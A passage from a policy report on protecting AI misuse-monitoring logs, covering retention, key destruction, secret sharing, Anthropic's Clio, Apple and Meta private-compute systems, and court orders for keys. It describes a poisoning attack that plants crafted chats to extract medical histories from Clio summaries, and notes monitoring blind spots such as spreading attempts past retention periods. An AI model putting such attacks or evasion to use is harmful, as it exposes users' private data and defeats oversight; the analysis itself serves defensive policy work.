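These laws mostly protect people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Catching a virus is not a crime, and the aviation programmes protect honest mistakes but exclude deliberate and criminal acts, which are what misuse monitoring is meant to detect. If a pilot reported smuggling drugs, NASA would send the report to the Justice Department with the pilot's name, and a user who asks Claude for help with a nerve agent has no stronger claim to immunity.

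The argument from candour also applies differently to AI monitoring logs. Pilots report mistakes because the law protects them, and everyone who flies benefits. Society gains nothing from encouraging people to describe planned attacks to a chatbot in confidence, unless it helps someone find those people. The argument is stronger for users who mention suicidal thoughts or an addiction, and strongest for the millions whom a classifier flags by mistake.

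Aviation law fits model oversight much better. An AI company that studies its system's failures is like an airline that studies its landings, and an engineer who reports a skipped safety test is like a pilot who reports a missed instruction. Legislators could protect such records from routine enforcement on the FAA's terms, with exceptions for deliberate acts and a duty to fix the problems the company finds. They should still allow disclosure under a provision like section 1154, because a person harmed by a chatbot's answer may have no other evidence. Canada's Supreme Court made the same point about injured passengers.

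For misuse logs, Singapore's 2021 law is a closer model. It lets police use the data only for the crimes it lists. For AI logs, the list could be limited to imminent threats to life and the catastrophic dangers described in the Institute for Law and AI's proposal.

A judge would also find it harder to review AI logs in private. The judge in the Flight 3407 case could listen to the whole recording, but no judge can read 20 million conversations before deciding whether to release them. The court would need to appoint an independent expert to search them or examine a sample.

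Finally, somebody has to invoke the protection. Colgan Air argued for its dead pilots' privacy while defending itself against claims that they had caused the crash. An AI company might likewise cite users' privacy to withhold logs that embarrass it, but hand over logs that help its case. Users usually don't know that their conversations are in dispute, so a statute would have to let an independent body object on their behalf.

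## Encryption, aggregation and deletion as limits on what a log can be used for

Statutes that protect safety records don't remove them, so a later law, a court order or a dishonest official can still make them available for other uses. Engineers can reduce what is available by deleting conversations early, keeping only summaries of large groups of them, or encrypting the text. Anthropic, Apple and Meta have built large systems on these ideas, and outside researchers have found weaknesses in two of those systems.

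### Deleting records and destroying keys

Suppose an AI company handles 100 million conversations a day. If it keeps them all for 30 days, it holds 3 billion at any time. If it keeps only the 0.1% that a classifier flags, but keeps those for two years, it holds 73 million, about 2.4% as many. This smaller archive contains the conversations that police and blackmailers would most like to read, and each one stays exposed about 24 times as long.

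A company that keeps all conversations for 30 days, and flagged ones under a separate rule, holds about 3.07 billion, nearly all of them unflagged. Cutting the general period to seven days would remove 2.3 billion, far more than any change to the rule on flagged conversations could.

Deletion is difficult because copies survive in backups and test databases. To address this, a company can encrypt each record with its own key and store the keys in a small, separate system. When it destroys a record's key on the scheduled day, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups. The method fails if somebody has saved the key or a decrypted copy. A litigation hold also interrupts it, because a company that must preserve evidence may not destroy the keys needed to read it.

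### Checking and recording access

Purpose-based access control labels each record with its permitted purposes, and the database rejects requests made for any other. But a requester can lie about the purpose, as the health office in Mainz did when it invented an infection to get through a similar check. A stricter database would require the number of an open investigation and release only the conversations that belong to it. An advertising program would have no such number, although a dishonest investigator could still open a false case.

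An append-only access record lists everyone who has opened a file and is designed to reveal any alteration. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. The record deters people who expect somebody to read it, but it doesn't prevent misuse, and it misses anyone who reaches the data by another route.

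### Sharing a key among three holders

A company can also prevent any one person from decrypting a log alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 11, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The company picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 11 + 4*x*. It then gives one point to each of three holders:

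- the safety team gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 15;
- an outside auditor gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 19, or 2 modulo 17;
- a privacy regulator gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 23, or 6 modulo 17.

To recover the key, the safety team and the auditor subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 15 = −13, which equals 4 modulo 17. Moving back one step from 15 gives the key, 15 − 4 = 11. Any other pair can also recover the key. The regulator alone learns nothing about the key from its share, 6, because for every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one slope would produce that share.

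Real keys are far larger numbers. In threshold decryption, a refinement of this method, the holders decrypt a file together without assembling the key, so none of them can keep it. If any two of three holders are enough, files can still be decrypted after one share is lost. The system protects users only if each holder asks why the others want the file opened.

### Anthropic's Clio

Clio is Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude without reading their conversations. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, a conversation passes through these stages:

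1. A model reads it and answers a question, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

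Clio limits what analysts read by showing them the surviving summaries and counts. Anthropic still keeps the conversations on its servers for as long as its retention policy allows, so Clio doesn't reduce what a court could order the company to produce.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics were already known. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no group summary contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough for summaries to be used widely.

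The tool can also check the monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared groups of chats with the flags that Anthropic's classifiers had raised. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An engineer can correct errors like these without knowing who wrote the chats.

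For misuse investigations, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff may see these results. The privacy of the research version therefore depends on settings that the company can change.

### An attack on the summaries

A malicious outsider may be able to extract private details from the research version too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Clio on their own computers and planted specially written chats among the data. They assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted, and its confident answers were almost always right. It succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations.

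Anthropic acknowledged the risk from this kind of attack and described better filters it was exploring. In August 2026 it published summaries it had produced for studies by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

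Anthropic considers planting chats far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know the details in advance, and that malicious actors already send Claude enormous numbers of messages. Anthropic is probably right about occasional studies with secret dates, but if it published summaries continuously, attackers would no longer have to guess the dates.

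Counts can reveal information about individuals even without an attack. If a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining one must be "high". Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it exposes something about an identifiable person. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, can limit what anyone learns about one user, but Clio's designers found it hard to apply to written summaries.

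### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, keeps no conversations. It handles requests that are too demanding for the AI model on a customer's phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back the answer, then deletes it and the request.

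The phone needs a way to check that the server behaves this way. In hardware attestation, a chip in the server takes a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. The phone compares this fingerprint with a public list of approved software and sends nothing if there is no match. Researchers can inspect the software on the list.

Apple also left out the tools engineers normally use to look inside a running server, saying it "intentionally did not include remote shell or interactive debugging mechanisms" (quoted in Gruber, 2024). Even an employee with every available permission should therefore be unable to open a customer's request. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), thought Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing if it used the servers only to answer requests, but that some data would inevitably remain if it trained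 models on them.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, for models it had built with Google's Gemini technology. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, phones still accept only software that Apple has approved, and an append-only ledger lists every Google machine in use. For components that could leak data, at least two independent suppliers must vouch for the software, so that one corrupt supplier could not fake the check alone.

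Private Cloud Compute, like the exposure-notification system that Apple and Google built during the pandemic, keeps no central record that anyone could demand, so safety investigators have nothing to examine either.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, where the company can't normally read messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how a phone connects to it. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running WhatsApp without showing whose phone it is. An outside relay hides the phone's internet address while the system chooses a server. The phone then checks the server's software against a list kept by another company, Cloudflare, and opens an encrypted connection. The server stores nothing between requests, so in a longer chat the phone resends the whole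 history with each request.

Meta's engineers still need to know when something breaks, so the server can export an error message, but only if the message matches a pattern that staff approved in advance as free of user data. This filter is part of the software that the phone checks, so Meta could not loosen it without changing the software's fingerprint. The same method could restrict a safety log so that the server releases the number of refused weapons requests but never their text.

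If the model needs a web search, it sends up to five queries from the protected server to Meta, each at most 100 characters long, in readable form and without the user's identity. A query about a rare disease in a small town might still reveal a lot. Users can see the queries and turn searching off. Meta also treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as outside the system's scope, and it doesn't let researchers examine the models or their instructions.

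Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit before launch found 28 problems in the system, eight of them serious. For example, the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the server's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. Meta fully fixed 16 problems, partly fixed four and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

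TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public list and found 30 still in their initial state and ten not yet set up. A phone's check gives outsiders little assurance if they can't look up what the phone checked against, though these findings don't show that Meta could read any chats.

### Encrypted chatbots and private alerts

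On May 13, 2026, Meta used Private Processing to launch Incognito Chat, a mode of its AI assistant that saves and logs nothing. *The Day the Provider* (2026) calls it the first real deployment of a chatbot whose provider limits its own access "by architecture rather than by policy". MacRumors (2026) reports that safety depends on the model refusing harmful requests. Without a log, no investigator will see the attempts if a user rephrases a forbidden request a hundred times.

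Confer, a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal, also encrypts chats on the user's device and processes them on protected hardware, according to heise online's *Confer*. It needs that hardware because the model has to read a prompt to answer it. Client-side encryption, in which the user's device holds the key, therefore protects chats in storage but not while the model is processing them.

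OpenAI has moved more slowly with ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the company was seriously considering encryption, probably for temporary chats first, but had no timeline (Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025)). OpenAI later put client-side encryption on its "long-term roadmap" while fighting the *New York Times* demand for chats.

OpenAI is trying to maintain some monitoring of business customers' use without keeping a readable log. Its earlier checks for customers with zero data retention examined each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps the text or its encryption key. OpenAI now lists the arrangement in its developer documentation.

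This arrangement works well when a bank's employee misuses the model, because the bank has good reason to help. It works much less well when the customer itself is planning an attack, since the customer can refuse to share the text. OpenAI could still close the account based on the alerts.

### Keeping names apart from activity

A company can also keep the activity readable and put the names out of reach. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, by He, Shan and colleagues (2026), describes a Chinese national identity system for AI agents that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. It divides the information between two government bodies:

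- The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person and links the name to a reference number. It never learns which agents the person runs.
- The State Information Center links the same reference number to the person's agents. It never learns the name.

An online service that deals with an agent can confirm that a verified person is behind it, but not who that person is. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority must compel the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then compel the ministry to match it to a name. A thief who breaks into one database gets only half of the link between the agent and the name.

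He and colleagues, who work for the State Information Center and other organizations involved in the system, call the separation "structural and procedural, not cryptographic". They concede that its main weakness is that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. Each agency keeps its own record of requests, but no overseer can currently combine the two to check a complete trace, and the person traced isn't told. They write that cryptographic key-sharing would resist abuse better, but that the state would probably appoint the key holders too. Preventing abuse therefore depends on courts and overseers rather than on the technology.

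For an AI company, the equivalent would be to store conversations under code numbers while an outside body holds the customers' names. This would go further than the watertight separation that EU law requires for IP addresses, where one provider keeps both sets of data. The company would need the outside body's help to name a user to the police, so that body could first ask whether the threat was real.

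### An order to hand over keys

In 2013 the FBI wanted metadata from one account at Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. A federal court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to surrender the private keys that protected traffic to the whole site. Levison first supplied them as an 11-page printout in tiny type, so the court fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He did so two days later and then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his legal arguments in time.

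If a company protects all its logs with one master key, an order about one customer can expose everyone, as in Lavabit's case. If each record has its own key, the company can hand over only what the order covers. It can't surrender keys it has already destroyed, but this protects it only if it destroyed them on schedule and not in response to the order. If a key is split among three holders so that any two can reconstruct it, a court has to order at least two of them to cooperate. That is a real obstacle only if the holders have independent grounds to object or are in different countries.

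### An order to write new software

Apple faced a different demand in February 2016, when a magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would remove an iPhone's limits on guessing the passcode. The locked phone, which the FBI held, belonged to one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and Apple had no key to it. Apple refused, and the government withdrew the case in March after someone else had unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order. In a drug case in New York, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request.

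The question is still open in the United States, and it matters greatly for systems that keep no data. A court could not make Apple produce past requests to Private Cloud Compute, because the system does not keep them, but it might order Apple to write a version that records future ones. Phones would not send requests to servers running that version unless Apple added it to the public list, where researchers could find it. The system also prevents Apple from steering one customer's requests to a chosen server, so a version meant to record one suspect would have to run on servers that handle everyone's requests. However, Apple also writes the phones' software, so a court could in principle order Apple to change the check that phones make before sending a request.

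### Collusion and dishonest insiders

Most of the measures stop a single dishonest employee, which is the easiest threat to stop, but two people working together can defeat several of them. The table describes how the measures perform when engineers have built them correctly, and the audit of Meta's system shows that it is optimistic to assume they have.

| Measure | Order for keys | Order for new software | Collusion | One insider |
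|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose labels | No protection | No protection | Weak | Good, unless the insider can invent a case |
| Append-only access record | Shows what the company opened | May miss a new route to the data | Weak without an outside auditor | Deters, but doesn't prevent |
| Keys destroyed on schedule | Protects expired records | Protects expired records only | Fails if anyone kept a copy | Fails if the insider kept a copy |
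| Key shared among three | Court must compel two holders | New software could copy text before encryption | Any two holders can decrypt | Strong |
| Attested servers with no storage | No old requests to decrypt | Public list should reveal the change | Operator and chip maker could defeat it | Strong |
| Summaries only, with the text deleted | No text to decrypt | Future text exposed | Little left to combine | Little left to steal |
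| Names held by another body | Court must compel both bodies | Company could start asking for names | The two bodies can identify anyone | Strong |

Only the public list of software offers much protection against an order that applies to future conversations. Companies can combine measures cheaply. For instance, a shared key would protect a flagged chat during the months before its scheduled deletion.

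### What investigators lose

Each of these limits makes some dangerous behaviour harder to find. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but together they revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic banned. If Anthropic had deleted each harmless-looking chat within an hour, it would have had nothing to compare. An attacker who knows the retention period can also spread attempts over a longer time.

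Group summaries preserve such patterns but lose rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. One person designing a pathogen will never form a group of the minimum size. Summaries can also mislead. Anthropic found that errors caused by a badly worded question were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. It also warns researchers that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst" about what users were doing.

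The hardest loss to avoid is evidence that nobody yet knows is important. Suppose a company discovers in April that attackers have been using a new trick since January. If it keeps every chat for 30 days, it can study the most recent attacks but not the first ones, which might show who invented the trick. If it keeps only flagged chats, it may have no examples, because its classifier had not been trained to recognise the trick.

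Innocent users can also lose evidence they need to appeal a mistaken ban or sue over a harmful answer. Letting users keep their own signed copy would help in both cases without enlarging the company's archive.

A company could recover part of what investigators lose by keeping all text for a few months, encrypted under a key shared by its safety team and an outside holder, who would open it only when a new threat gave them a reason to search. That would keep out advertisers and curious staff, but it would also recreate the archive of billions of conversations, which a court could order the holders to unlock. Whether the extra evidence justifies that risk depends on how often late searches find serious attacks. AI companies could help settle this by publishing the age of the records their investigations used.
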